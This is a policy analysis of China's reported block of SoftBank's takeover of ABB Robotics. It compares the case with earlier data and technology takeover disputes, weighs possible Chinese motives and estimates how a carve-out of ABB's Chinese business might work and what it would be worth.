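There is no public evidence that SoftBank offered or refused to store data in China, keep them from OpenAI or accept audits. The review was confidential, so an offer could easily have stayed secret. The only remedy mentioned in the press reports is the transfer of parts of the business to Chinese owners. After the decision, the Financial Times' sources said a new attempt at approval was under consideration, according to Inside IT. The reports do not include the terms it might offer.

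## Other takeovers judged on data or technology

Governments have stopped takeovers over data and technology before, and some have accepted promises instead. In 2020 the United States made a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr, reportedly because of its users' personal records. In 2016 Germany let a Chinese company buy Kuka, one of ABB's main rivals in industrial robots. In April 2026 China's Security Review Office ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to give up the AI company Manus.

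If the reported reason is right, the ABB decision differs from all of these cases because the data come from machines rather than people, and the feared recipient is OpenAI, in which the buyer has only a minority stake. China had already used its review to stop a sale between two foreign companies in the Manus case, though that case is a weaker precedent for ABB than it seems.

### How Manus moved from Beijing to Meta

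Manus develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research with little human help. Its founder, Xiao Hong, started a software company in Wuhan in about 2015. Engineers at a later company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, reportedly wrote the early version of Manus, according to a Chinese lawyer's analysis for the legal publisher Chambers. A Singapore company with nearly the same name as the Beijing one dates from about 2023.

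Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million from investors led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. In July it announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore, which Fortune (2026) calls a popular destination for companies that want to distance themselves from China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

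Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. Neither side disclosed the price, but press reports put it at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" in Manus, as Fortune (2025) reported, and that Manus would end its operations in China. The Chinese internet company Tencent was an early investor, so the promise probably helped to reassure Washington, but it also gave Beijing a reason to object. Morgan Lewis argues that such steps do not remove regulatory risk and may only move it from one country to the other.

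Ten days after the purchase, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would check whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology trade and overseas investment, according to China Daily.

### The order and its effects

The Security Review Office decided the case in a single sentence on 27 April 2026. In Crellin's translation (*China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026), the NDRC would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus", and the parties had to withdraw from the acquisition. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

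The order refers to the Manus "project", not to a particular company. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm commentary, takes this as a sign that officials were looking past the Singapore company to the Chinese business behind it. The Chambers analysis is more cautious because the order does not specify which companies, technology, data or staff make up the project.

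Meta had already integrated Manus into its own operations, and O'Melveny says China had never before used the Measures to undo a completed purchase. Even so, the parties undid this one in less than six months. Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June. That month, early investors including Tencent were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

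On 8 October Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million and was operating independently again, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The upheaval does not seem to have hurt sales. By June, Manus's revenue was reportedly running at about $500 million a year, five times its level when Meta bought it. The company was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing and may leave Manus with closer ties to China than it had when Meta bought it.

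As part of its separation from Meta, Manus also announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete the data some users had generated since the day of the purchase. These users could back up their data and restore it two days later. Manus said that regulators in unnamed "specific jurisdictions" required the deletion. Meta lost its access, but the data did not move to China. Manus said that it stores its data in the United States and Singapore.

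### What China may have wanted to keep

With no official explanation, outsiders had to infer the reasons. Kenneth Zhou, a Beijing lawyer writing for the International Bar Association, identified four likely concerns:

- AI technology developed largely in China would pass to a foreign company.
- So would user and training data connected to China.
- The move to Singapore looked like an attempt to escape Chinese regulation.
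- The sale would strengthen the United States in its competition with China over AI.

Xu Shan, a department director at the AI institute of CAICT, a Chinese government research academy, came closer to an official explanation. In remarks translated in Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*, Xu said the review was necessary because Meta's control would effectively move the core technology and team abroad. Xu pointed to the shift of ownership abroad, the growing concentration of algorithm development and model training in Singapore, and the absorption of the technical team into a foreign company.

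Data was therefore one of several suspected reasons, and technology and people seem to have mattered more. Manus's data stayed abroad after the separation, which fits this reading. Officials may still have been concerned about data, though, if they cared more about Meta having it than about where the servers were.

The Manus case also suggests why officials might prohibit a purchase when they have narrower tools for controlling exports. Morgan Lewis notes that the catalogue of controlled technologies had no specific entry for AI agents or large language models. According to O'Melveny, the export and data rules could not have addressed a change of owner or reversed the sale. Merger review could have done both, but officials would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish their reasons.

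ABB's robot data pose a similar problem, because the export rules may not cover much of the data or the models trained on them. A ban on the purchase covers the data, the models and the engineers' know-how together, and officials do not have to show that those rules list any of them.

### Grindr and access to personal data

The best-known example of a government treating ownership as a route to data is the United States' intervention in the Chinese ownership of Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men. Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought about 60% of Grindr for $93 million in 2016 and the rest for $152 million in 2018. Kunlun did not submit either purchase to CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment, but the committee later intervened.

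Grindr held its users' private messages and locations, and some users' HIV status. The committee published no reasons, but outside experts thought it feared that Chinese intelligence could use such records to blackmail American officials or soldiers. In 2019 Reuters reported, citing former employees, that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to the personal information of millions of Americans. Reuters found no evidence that anyone had misused the information.

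In May 2019 Kunlun announced that it had agreed with the committee to sell Grindr by the end of June 2020. The agreement also barred Grindr from sending sensitive user data to China until then. In June 2020 Kunlun completed the sale to an American investor group for about $608 million.

The committee evidently accepted limits on data as a temporary measure but not as a permanent substitute for a sale. Chinese officials could cite this to defend their own refusal. However, the owner's staff in the American case had reportedly already seen the data, whereas SoftBank had never had access to ABB's.

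The Grindr and ABB cases also differ in how much data it would take to cause harm. Even a small leak from Grindr would have been serious, because one private message can be enough to blackmail someone. Robot recordings would help an AI developer only in large and varied collections. Grindr is a closer parallel for the exposure of a sensitive factory, where a single file could also do damage.

The United States applied similar reasoning to TikTok, the video app that belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, but gave its reasons publicly. Congress issued a report on the risks before it passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell the American business or see the app barred. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 and, according to Chambers, gave weight to the amount of data on TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. In early 2026 the business passed to a joint venture with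 mostly American owners, in which ByteDance kept just under 20%. ByteDance had a hearing and could read the case against it, while SoftBank's investors and the public still cannot read the case against the ABB purchase.

### Kuka and the sale of a robot maker to China

Kuka, based in Augsburg, Germany, makes robot arms for many of the same kinds of customers as ABB. In 2016 Midea, a Chinese maker of home appliances, offered €115 a share for Kuka, valuing it at about €4.6 billion. German and European politicians worried about losing a leading robot maker and about who would have access to its customers' production data. Germany's economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, looked for a European bidder, but none came forward.

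Germany could have examined the purchase, because its rules already covered buyers from outside the EU who acquired at least 25% of a company. But the government could prohibit a purchase only if it threatened public order or security. In August 2016 the ministry said it saw no such threat and would not open a formal review. Midea ended up with about 95% of the shares.

Midea made promises to Kuka but not to the German government. In an agreement that ran until the end of 2023, it promised to preserve Kuka's headquarters, factories and jobs and to keep Kuka's customers' and suppliers' data confidential. No public evidence has emerged that Midea broke the promise about data, though outsiders would have had little chance of finding out. The American authorities demanded more than the German ones, and Kuka sold its American aerospace business to help win American approval.

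Germany then tightened its rules. In 2017 it gave officials more time for reviews and listed types of critical infrastructure that deserved special attention. In 2018 it lowered the threshold for reviewing purchases of the most sensitive companies to 10% of the voting rights. A 2020 reform allowed the government to act if a purchase was likely to impair public order or security, rather than only if it posed an actual threat. In 2021 Germany added AI and some specialised robots to the list of fields in which foreign buyers must notify the government.

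The EU adopted its first common framework for screening foreign investment in 2019, and it has applied since October 2020. Under the framework, each country makes the final decision and may consider a deal's effects on technologies such as robotics and AI, as well as whether it would give the buyer access to sensitive information, including personal data. A German minister who wanted to stop the Kuka sale today would therefore have a much better legal basis than Gabriel had.

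The German commentator Weiß (2026), in *ABB sitzt in Zürich, doch Peking sagt Nein zum Robotikdeal*, recalls the Kuka sale and argues that China now treats robotics as a strategic good and has a say over it even at Western companies. China does have a say over ABB's Chinese business, but it would have one over the rest only if it could also block a sale that excluded the Chinese business.

### The cases compared

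| | Manus | Grindr | Kuka | ABB Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Meta (United States) | Kunlun (China) | Midea (China) | SoftBank (Japan) |
| Where the target was based | Singapore, after a move from China | United States | Germany | Switzerland, with a large business in China |
| Had the deal closed? | Yes, four months before the order | Yes, more than a year before the agreement to sell | No | No |
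| What was at stake | AI technology and staff, possibly data | Users' personal records | Robot technology and customers' production data | Reportedly robotics data and intellectual property |
| Published reasons | None | None | Germany said it saw no threat | None |
| Remedy | Undo the purchase | Sell the company | None from Germany, though Midea made promises to Kuka | Ban on buying the Chinese business |

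SoftBank is better off than Meta and Kunlun in one respect, because it had not yet paid for the business or combined it with its own.

### How far Manus is a precedent

China's authority over the Manus sale was harder to establish. Manus had closed its Chinese operations and moved its staff before the sale, so officials had to rely on the Chinese origins of its technology and team. They did not need that argument for ABB, because SoftBank was going to acquire a working factory in Shanghai.

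The reasoning that analysts attribute to the office in the Manus case would give China only a limited claim over ABB. Morgan Lewis says the office looked at where engineers had developed the technology and how it had left China. ABB's robot business began at the Swedish company ASEA, which introduced its first electric robot in 1974. Chinese officials could claim an interest in what ABB's engineers developed in Shanghai, but hardly in the whole division. This fits the companies' account that the ban applies only in China, whereas the Manus order covered the entire business.

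Some analysts doubted that Manus was a precedent. BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* calls it a likely outlier, because Manus had allegedly moved intellectual property to Singapore without the proper approvals and then sold itself to an American company. The paper adds that many other AI and robotics companies with links to China completed cross-border mergers or listings without trouble.

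The ABB decision weakens the argument that the Manus decision was only a punishment for evasion. ABB was not a Chinese company trying to leave, and SoftBank had made Chinese approval a condition of the purchase from the start. No report accuses either company of evading the rules, so the office would have had no similar reason to stop SoftBank.

Chinese officials also took an interest in foreign purchases of machinery makers long before the AI boom. *No more middle ground* (Tao, 2026) says that China had rarely used its security review, but cites as an early example the American investment firm Carlyle's attempt to buy the construction machinery maker XCMG in 2005. Carlyle repeatedly reduced the stake it was seeking and gave up in 2008. The parallel with ABB is loose because XCMG was a Chinese state-owned company, but officials were evidently willing to resist the sale of a machine maker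 for reasons other than AI training data.

China is also not the first to disrupt a sale between companies based elsewhere. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, on competition grounds. As Chambers explains, the contract made European approval a condition of closing, so the whole deal collapsed. SoftBank's agreement also makes China's approval a condition of closing.

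The Manus case therefore made a Chinese refusal more likely, but it is weak evidence on whether data was the reason in ABB's case. The buyer of Manus was a leading AI developer and would have received the technology directly, whereas the reported fear about ABB involves a further transfer, from SoftBank to a company it does not control. SoftBank's lenders do not seem to have seen the Manus order as a warning for them, since they agreed to finance the ABB purchase more than three months later.

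## Other explanations for the decision

Chinese officials may have blocked the purchase for reasons that had little to do with robotics data. They may have wanted to retaliate against Japan in a dispute over Taiwan, build up China's own robot industry, or keep ABB Robotics away from an ally of American AI companies. They may also have wanted better terms or a Chinese buyer.

Industrial policy is the best supported of these explanations. Sources told the Financial Times that officials had asked whether ABB's intellectual property had to stay in China and had considered Chinese owners for parts of the business. The other explanations rest mainly on timing and on what is known about SoftBank.

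### The dispute with Japan

On 7 November 2025, a month after ABB and SoftBank signed their agreement, Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Japanese law allows the country's forces to fight alongside an ally in such a situation, even if nobody has attacked Japan. China, which regards Taiwan as its own territory, demanded that Takaichi withdraw the remark, but she refused.

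China then advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it banned exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japan's military and to anyone whose use of them would strengthen that military. These goods include some rare earths and other critical minerals that Japanese manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

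Blocking a famous Japanese company's largest robotics purchase would fit this pattern. Sputnik's Chinese-language service (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) comes closest to giving this explanation. It argues that the transfer of ABB's Chinese operations and technology to a Japanese buyer was always the part of the deal most likely to be vetoed. But it mentions neither Taiwan nor Takaichi and offers no evidence that the buyer's nationality was the problem. An American buyer would probably have faced at least as great a risk of a veto.

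The dispute was also almost a year old when the office decided. SoftBank knew about it throughout the review and still expected approval, which suggests that the reviewers had not treated its nationality as an obstacle, although SoftBank may have misjudged the politics.

China also does not object in principle to Japanese companies making robots there. The Express Tribune's *SoftBank to buy ABB's robot business for $5.4 billion* names Fanuc and Yaskawa, both Japanese, among the division's main competitors. Both have factories in China, and Fanuc's business there is a joint venture with state-controlled Shanghai Electric. Officials who wanted to punish Japan might still prefer to stop a new purchase, because acting against existing factories would also hurt Chinese workers and customers.

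Retaliation usually works better when the other side can see it. China announced its travel advice and export ban publicly, but it notified SoftBank of the prohibition privately, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. This is only weak evidence that the block was not retaliation, because China has sometimes punished foreign companies without admitting it. In 2017, after the South Korean company Lotte provided land for an American missile-defence system, Chinese authorities closed dozens of its stores, citing fire safety.

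The best test of whether the dispute led to this refusal would be to compare SoftBank with other Japanese buyers. The dispute would be a strong candidate if the office had stopped most Japanese purchases of Chinese technology businesses since November 2025, and an unlikely reason if it had cleared several. The reports on ABB mention no other Japanese purchase that China either approved or stopped during the dispute, so there is no evidence of a wider block on Japanese buyers. But the office does not publish its clearances, and a buyer who expects a refusal can withdraw quietly, so there is no good evidence against a wider block either.

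### China's robot industry

China has treated robots as a priority since at least 2015, when it included them in its industrial plan, Made in China 2025. In October 2025, the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan named "embodied AI", AI that controls robots and other machines, as a future source of growth. The officials who judged the sale work for the NDRC, which drafts the five-year plans and is responsible for China's industrial strategy.

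The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's worldwide association, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, of which factories in China installed 295,000, or 54%. Chinese manufacturers outsold foreign ones at home that year for the first time. The figures below combine the federation's totals and market shares for two years:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed in China | 276,000 | 295,000 |
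| Chinese manufacturers' share | 47% | 57% |
| Robots from Chinese manufacturers | about 130,000 | about 168,000 |
| Robots from foreign manufacturers | about 146,000 | about 127,000 |

Foreign manufacturers sold about 13% fewer robots in a market that grew by 7%. Sputnik gives almost the same shares, 47% and 58%, citing unnamed industry data.

ABB still has a substantial business in China. The country supplied about 23% of the robotics division's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Reuters figures quoted in Век's *Китай заблокировал сделку ABB и SoftBank на $5,4 млрд* (2026), a Russian news report. That is lower than the 30% share of business reported elsewhere. Applied to the division's 2024 revenue, these shares imply annual sales in China of $520 million to $680 million.

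Officials could have had an industrial motive, either to keep ABB's technology and production in China or to help ABB's Chinese competitors. There is better evidence that they wanted to keep the technology. Век, citing the Financial Times, writes that regulators studied ABB's production chains in detail, as well as the possible transfer of know-how and data abroad. Regulators worried only about AI training data would have had little reason to examine production chains. Doing so makes more sense if they also cared about where ABB designs and builds its robots and who supplies the parts.

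SoftBank had no obvious reason to move the factory, because it would want to keep the Chinese customers that the factory supplies. Research is easier to move. SoftBank planned to combine ABB's expertise with that of its other robotics companies, several of them American, and could have moved the most valuable engineering to their laboratories while the Shanghai plant kept making robot arms. ABB could have moved research abroad too, but it was not trying to merge the division with a group of foreign AI companies.

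Protecting Chinese robot makers is a weaker explanation, because they were already outcompeting foreign rivals. In November 2025 an NDRC spokesperson warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots, with more than 150 Chinese companies making them. An agency worried about too many robot makers has less reason to protect them from a foreign competitor, although humanoids and factory arms are different products.

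Blocking the sale also leaves ABB's robotics business in the market, under an owner that has decided to sell it after what The Express Tribune calls "years of struggling sales and falling profitability". Uncertainty might drive away some customers and engineers, which would help Chinese competitors. SoftBank would probably have been a more ambitious owner, so keeping it out could also help them. But these gains are modest for a government that also wants to attract foreign investors.

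A sale of the Chinese business to a Chinese company would bring much larger gains. Foreign manufacturers have kept a stronger position in demanding work such as welding car bodies, and the buyer would acquire a modern factory, experienced engineers, relationships with carmakers and perhaps a licence to ABB's designs. The reported discussion of Chinese owners is therefore the best evidence that industrial policy played a part. But that report comes from the same unnamed sources as the data concern, so both explanations depend on the same article.

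### Rivalry with the United States

SoftBank is Japanese, but much of its money is in American AI. It led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025 and bought the American chip designer Ampere for $6.5 billion, The Express Tribune reported. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI and is helping to build its data centres. A Chinese official could see a sale to SoftBank as adding one of the world's largest robot makers to an American alliance that supplies chips, computing power and AI models.

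This objection differs from the data concern because rules on data storage would not address it. Even if no recording ever left China, ABB would still give SoftBank's AI companies a sales network, engineers and factories in which to try out their models.

China's past decisions on large takeovers offer some support. In 2018, during a trade dispute between China and the United States, the American chipmaker Qualcomm gave up its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch company NXP because China had not approved it. In 2023 Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor, also because China had not approved it. In July 2025 China cleared the American software company Synopsys to buy a competitor, Ansys, less than two weeks after the United States had lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China.

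These were merger reviews, which are supposed to concern competition. China never acknowledged a link to its relations with the United States, though the timing makes a link likely, at least for Synopsys. But all three buyers were American, and China delayed their purchases without formally prohibiting them. SoftBank is Japanese, and China banned its purchase outright. The precedents therefore show that rivalry with the United States can affect such decisions, but not that it decided this one.

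Judging by SoftBank's history, China is more likely to have objected to its investments than to its nationality. For years SoftBank was the largest shareholder in Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, and China evidently tolerated having a Japanese investor in that role. SoftBank has since sold almost all of its Alibaba shares and committed far more money to OpenAI.

The purchase would have done little for OpenAI financially. Investors had expected ABB Robotics to raise SoftBank's revenue and profit while SoftBank waited for OpenAI to go public, according to the Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网. But the division's yearly operating profit is less than half a percent of what SoftBank has agreed to invest in OpenAI. So if officials were worried about the rivalry with the United States, they must have been concerned about the robots rather than funding for OpenAI.

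The scope of the ban is harder to explain by rivalry. ABB also makes robots in Västerås, Sweden, and Auburn Hills, Michigan. A ban limited to China leaves SoftBank free to seek those factories and most of ABB's customers, which would still strengthen its AI group. Rivalry explains the decision better if officials expected the whole purchase to collapse without China. They would have had good reason to expect that, since SoftBank had agreed to buy the division in one piece, but their reported interest in a split suggests they did not.

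### A refusal as a bargaining move

Officials may have refused this deal to get a different one that they were willing to approve. SoftBank was reportedly considering seeking approval again, and according to Sputnik, it was trying to find out what the problem was and whether officials would reconsider the deal if its structure changed. SoftBank would be unlikely to do this if officials had told it that no version was acceptable.

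But if officials wanted concessions, the office could have sought them more easily by extending its review. The pressure on SoftBank to agree would have grown every week as the closing deadline approached. A formal prohibition reduces that pressure because SoftBank may walk away, and officials would have to explain to their superiors why they now wanted to approve a deal they had called a threat.

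Bargaining therefore explains the talks before the decision better than the decision itself. Perhaps the office demanded a Chinese owner for part of the business, SoftBank refused or offered too little, and officials then prohibited the purchase. That would fit the discussion of a split, and also SoftBank's surprise if the company had thought its offer was good enough. No report describes such an exchange.

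Sputnik draws the opposite conclusion from the companies' failure to announce a plan, taking it as a sign that there is no easy way around the refusal. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since companies negotiating with a government rarely publish their offers.

Bargaining also does not fully explain the decision, because officials must have wanted something from the bargain. Demanding Chinese ownership would serve industrial policy, and demanding audits and local data storage would serve data security. If officials were seeking a political concession from Tokyo or Washington, nothing SoftBank offered would have satisfied them.

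### Swiss and Chinese reactions

Swiss commentators treated the veto as a problem for European industry and world trade. News of it came when the "ink was barely dry" on a renewed free trade agreement between Switzerland and China, concluded in late October, according to Bilanz's *ABB in der geopolitischen Zange* (2026). The article describes ABB as caught in a technology war and says the NDRC's intervention shows how geopolitics can upset European industrial plans. Zulauf (2026), in *China blockiert Milliardenverkauf*, calls the possible failure of the sale another warning sign for world trade, which had been developing well.

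The trade agreement makes it unlikely that China was trying to punish Switzerland, because holding up the agreement would have been a better way to do so. The timing also shows that a trade agreement does little to protect a company in ABB's position. Such agreements mainly lower tariffs and other trade barriers, and governments normally keep the right to review investments for security.

Bilanz also explains ABB's original plan to list the robotics division on the stock market by pointing to Accelleron, the turbocharger business ABB listed in 2022, whose value has since risen by about 285%. A listing would have spread the robotics shares among many investors and given no single AI investor control, which would have removed several of the possible objections to SoftBank.

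China's foreign ministry gave AFP no explanation, and 凤凰网 presented the decision only as a setback to SoftBank's plans for physical AI. zhangxinyue reported that when ABB announced the sale a year earlier, staff at its Chinese robotics unit posted mixed reactions on social media, including jokes. None of this is evidence for one motive over another.

Xu Shan's explanation of the Manus decision is the closest thing to an expert Chinese account of the ABB block. Xu gave more weight to control over technology and staff than to data. That reasoning would support the industrial explanation if it also guided the ABB review, but Xu was discussing a company that had moved its technology out of China.

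### What each explanation predicts

Future decisions could show which motive mattered most. ABB might leave the Chinese business out of the sale (a carve-out), find a buyer from another country, or return with SoftBank and strict limits on the use of data. The explanations lead to different expectations about how Chinese officials would respond:

| Explanation | SoftBank buys everything except the Chinese business | A non-Japanese company buys the whole division | SoftBank buys the whole division under strict data terms |
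|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics data | Accept, if SoftBank has no access to Chinese data | Accept, unless the buyer is close to a foreign AI developer | Probably accept |
| Dispute with Japan | Accept, or obstruct it in other ways | Accept | Refuse until relations improve |
| Industrial policy | Accept, especially with a Chinese owner for the rest | Refuse, unless the buyer keeps technology and research in China | Refuse, unless the terms also cover technology |
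| Rivalry with the United States | Accept reluctantly, or obstruct it | Accept, unless the buyer has close ties to American AI | Refuse |
| Bargaining | Accept, if this is the structure officials wanted | Accept, if the buyer offers what SoftBank did not | Accept, if data terms were the aim |

A carve-out would do little to distinguish between the explanations, because almost all of them allow for it and officials might let the sale proceed only because they could not easily stop it. Active obstruction would be more informative. If Beijing pressured ABB's other businesses to stop SoftBank from buying factories in Sweden and Michigan, data from Chinese robots could hardly be the main reason.

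If SoftBank bid again with strict data terms, China's response would be a much better test. Approval would support the data explanation and suggest that the dispute with Japan and rivalry with the United States were unimportant. A refusal would be less conclusive, because officials might care about data but not trust SoftBank or its auditors.

A bid from, for example, a European engineering company with no stake in an AI developer would help distinguish between the dispute with Japan and industrial policy as reasons for the block. Officials should not object to such a buyer if they refused SoftBank because it was Japanese, but they would ask it many of the same questions they had asked SoftBank if they wanted to keep technology in China.

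These explanations are compatible. Officials at the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce may have supported the decision for different reasons. One official might have worried about data, while another might have seen a chance to strengthen a Chinese robot maker. The dispute with Japan might have made both less willing to give SoftBank the benefit of the doubt.

If officials refused because several moderate objections added up, strict data terms might remove enough of them for SoftBank to win approval. But if any one objection was enough to block the deal, SoftBank would have to resolve them all, and it cannot change its nationality or easily give up OpenAI.

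Chinese ownership of the Chinese business would satisfy most of these objections. It could keep the data and technology in China, give a local company a modern factory and leave SoftBank without control of the business. Officials with different motives could therefore all accept it, so their acceptance would be weak evidence of why they refused the original sale.

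## Selling the business without its Chinese part

SoftBank could still buy most of ABB Robotics if the Chinese business went to different owners. Bloomberg reported on such a carve-out on 7 November 2026, three days after SoftBank received the prohibition. By a rough estimate, SoftBank would then pay about $3.8 billion instead of $5.4 billion. The factories would be fairly easy to separate, because those in China make nearly all the robots ABB sells there, but the software would be much harder to divide.

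On 18 November Bilanz described the sale as on ice for the time being. Neither company had announced a split by then.

### How the split would work

ABB was already moving its robotics business, country by country, into the Zürich holding company. It expected the work to cost about $200 million, plus $400 million to $500 million in taxes on the local separations. ABB says the division has operated as a standalone unit within the group since the fourth quarter of 2025.

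Carving out China would be a second split, within the robotics business itself. ABB would leave the Chinese companies out of the holding company, or remove them if it had already put them in. It would then sell them to another buyer, and SoftBank would buy the smaller holding company under an amended contract.

ABB could sell the Chinese business to a Chinese buyer, which might need merger approval but would not need to pass the security review, because that covers only foreign investors. ABB could also keep the business, alone or with a Chinese partner. This would probably raise the fewest legal questions in Beijing, since ABB already owns it, but would leave ABB with part of a division it wanted to sell. SoftBank could hardly take even a minority stake, because the review's definition of control includes major influence over a company's decisions or technology.

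### What ABB would have to divide

The Shanghai factory is the simplest part to separate. ABB describes a "local-for-local" system with regional manufacturing hubs in Sweden, China and the United States, so the Swedish and American factories could probably keep running if Shanghai changed hands. But Shanghai is the hub for all of Asia, so SoftBank would need another source of robots for customers in countries such as South Korea and India. It could buy them from the separated Chinese company, ship them from Sweden or build a new factory. A new factory would cost little compared with the price of the division, but ABB took about four years to open the Shanghai factory after announcing it.

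Most of the 2,000 or more people who build, sell and repair ABB's robots in China could move with the business. The research staff are harder to assign, because ABB moved the worldwide headquarters of its robotics business to Shanghai in 2006 and has developed robots there since. If engineers in Shanghai wrote part of the software for a controller that ABB sells everywhere, both the Chinese business and the rest of the robotics business would need the right to use that software.

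Each company could own the technology its engineers had developed and license it to the other. Chinese officials would probably like this, since the Chinese company would keep its patents and still get designs from Sweden. SoftBank might need an export licence for some of the technology it received from the Chinese company.

The software raises a more lasting problem, because ABB says that more than 80% of what the division offers is "software/AI enabled". There are two basic ways to share it:

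- ABB could give the Chinese company a copy of the source code, and each company would then develop its own version. The Chinese company would be independent, but both would have to pay for development. Their robots would also gradually become incompatible. A carmaker such as BMW, which has factories in both Germany and China, might eventually have to write separate programs for the same job.
- SoftBank's company could keep developing the software and license each update to the Chinese company. This would be cheaper and keep the robots compatible, but the Chinese company would depend on SoftBank. The Security Review Office could see that as control over its technology.

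A compromise would be to license updates to the Chinese company for a few years while it builds its own development team. This would give customers time to adjust and set an end date, which officials could enforce, for the company's dependence on those updates.

Both companies would want to use the ABB name, which the rest of the ABB group will keep. Without an agreement on territories, a factory in Thailand could receive competing offers from two makers of ABB robots. Neither ABB nor SoftBank said in its announcement of the sale how long SoftBank could use the name, even if it bought the whole business.

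Customers also need support for many years after they buy a robot. Werner's *ABB Robotics generated $2.3 billion in revenue in 2025* lists field services, spare parts and digital services as part of the division's business. The Chinese company would take over this work in China, but it would need foreign parts for any imported robots. ABB's Chinese customers have their digital service contracts with ABB (China) Limited and its affiliates, so ABB may have to move those contracts before it can sell them. ABB would also have to set up a separate copy of its monitoring platform, move the Chinese accounts and backups to it, and cut off foreign staff's access.

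Manus and Meta cut their data and operational ties within about seven weeks of China's order. ABB and SoftBank would need much longer, because Manus had only about 100 employees and no factories.

### What the Chinese part is worth

The simplest estimate divides the price in proportion to revenue. The table applies this method to the division's 2024 revenue, using both published figures for China's share of the business, 30% and 23%.

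| | China's share is 30% | China's share is 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in China | $0.68 billion | $0.52 billion |
| Proportional value of the Chinese business | $1.61 billion | $1.24 billion |
| Price of everything else | $3.76 billion | $4.14 billion |

The choice of year makes little difference, since Werner reports that the division's revenue was $2.3 billion again in 2025. The assumption that a dollar of revenue is worth the same everywhere matters much more.

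Buyers usually care more about profit than revenue, and ABB has not published the robotics division's profit in China. According to SoftBank Group, the whole division earned $313 million in 2024 before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), or about 14% of revenue. SoftBank agreed to pay 17 times that amount. If competition from cheaper Chinese robots has reduced the margin in China to 8%, the Chinese business would be worth only about $0.9 billion at the same multiple and a 30% share of revenue.

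The software licence could change the value by a similar amount. If the Chinese company paid SoftBank's company 5% of its revenue for updates, it would pay about $34 million a year. At 17 times earnings, that would move nearly $600 million of value from the Chinese business to SoftBank's. SoftBank could reasonably ask for this fee, because robot sales in China now help pay for software development. Without the fee, the rest of the business would have to cover those costs from about 30% fewer sales.

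Bloomberg's report mentions a value of $2 billion to $3 billion. That is high if it refers only to the Chinese robotics business. At 17 times earnings, the business would need a margin of 17% to 26%, well above the division's average. A Chinese manufacturer might still pay that much for ABB's designs and relationships with carmakers. If the figure refers to the business outside China, SoftBank would pay roughly half the original price for more than two-thirds of the revenue. The figure might also cover other ABB operations in China, so it is a poor basis for estimating what SoftBank would pay.

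ABB would have limited bargaining power because potential buyers would know that the larger sale depended on this one, and Chinese officials could favour one bidder or discourage others. ABB's best protection against a low price would be to keep the Chinese business until it received a better offer.

### Whether a split would keep the data in China

A carve-out would address most of the reported data concern. SoftBank would not own the records that ABB's terms call device data, and its companies would lose the automatic right to use Chinese customers' content for product development. The company holding the data would have its own reasons to protect it. The conditions on data use discussed earlier would have given weaker protection, because they would have relied on a SoftBank subsidiary to refuse its parent's requests for data.

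Some data would still cross the border if the companies shared software. If a robot in a Chengdu car factory stopped because of a fault that the Chinese company's engineers could not explain, they would want help from the people who wrote the controller software, some of whom would now work for SoftBank. The engineers could send them the fault log and the robot's program, or let them view both remotely. More cautiously, the engineers could reproduce the fault on a test robot in Shanghai and send only the recording of that test.

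A few logs a month would be almost useless for training a robot foundation model. Sending a program from a sensitive factory could do more harm, but the Chinese company could decide case by case whether to send one.

SoftBank's company would send updates into China, and an update could contain a function that sends information back. The Chinese company could guard against this by inspecting the source code, distributing updates from its own servers and blocking unexpected connections. To do this, it would need the source code and enough skilled programmers, which is another reason for officials to want it to have its own development team.

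The licence could also expose information from Chinese factories in a less obvious way. Technology licences sometimes require the user to share improvements with the owner. If the Chinese company trained a model on recordings from its customers' factories, such a clause could oblige it to give the model to SoftBank, even though the recordings never left China. The companies could avoid this by excluding trained models from the clause.

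A split would therefore protect the data well, but ABB would have to divide a product range, a brand and a software system to prevent transfers that a strict ban on foreign access might have largely stopped. That disruption is easier to justify if officials also wanted the technology, the engineers or the factory under Chinese control.

### Other ways to save or replace the sale

SoftBank could apply again for the whole business. If the office accepted its offer, ABB would receive the full price and customers would keep a single supplier. But if the 15-day first stage of a new review started at the beginning of December 2026 and the office used its full normal time limits, the decision would not come until about May 2027, and the office could extend the review further. SoftBank would also have to offer something new, which the office might still reject.

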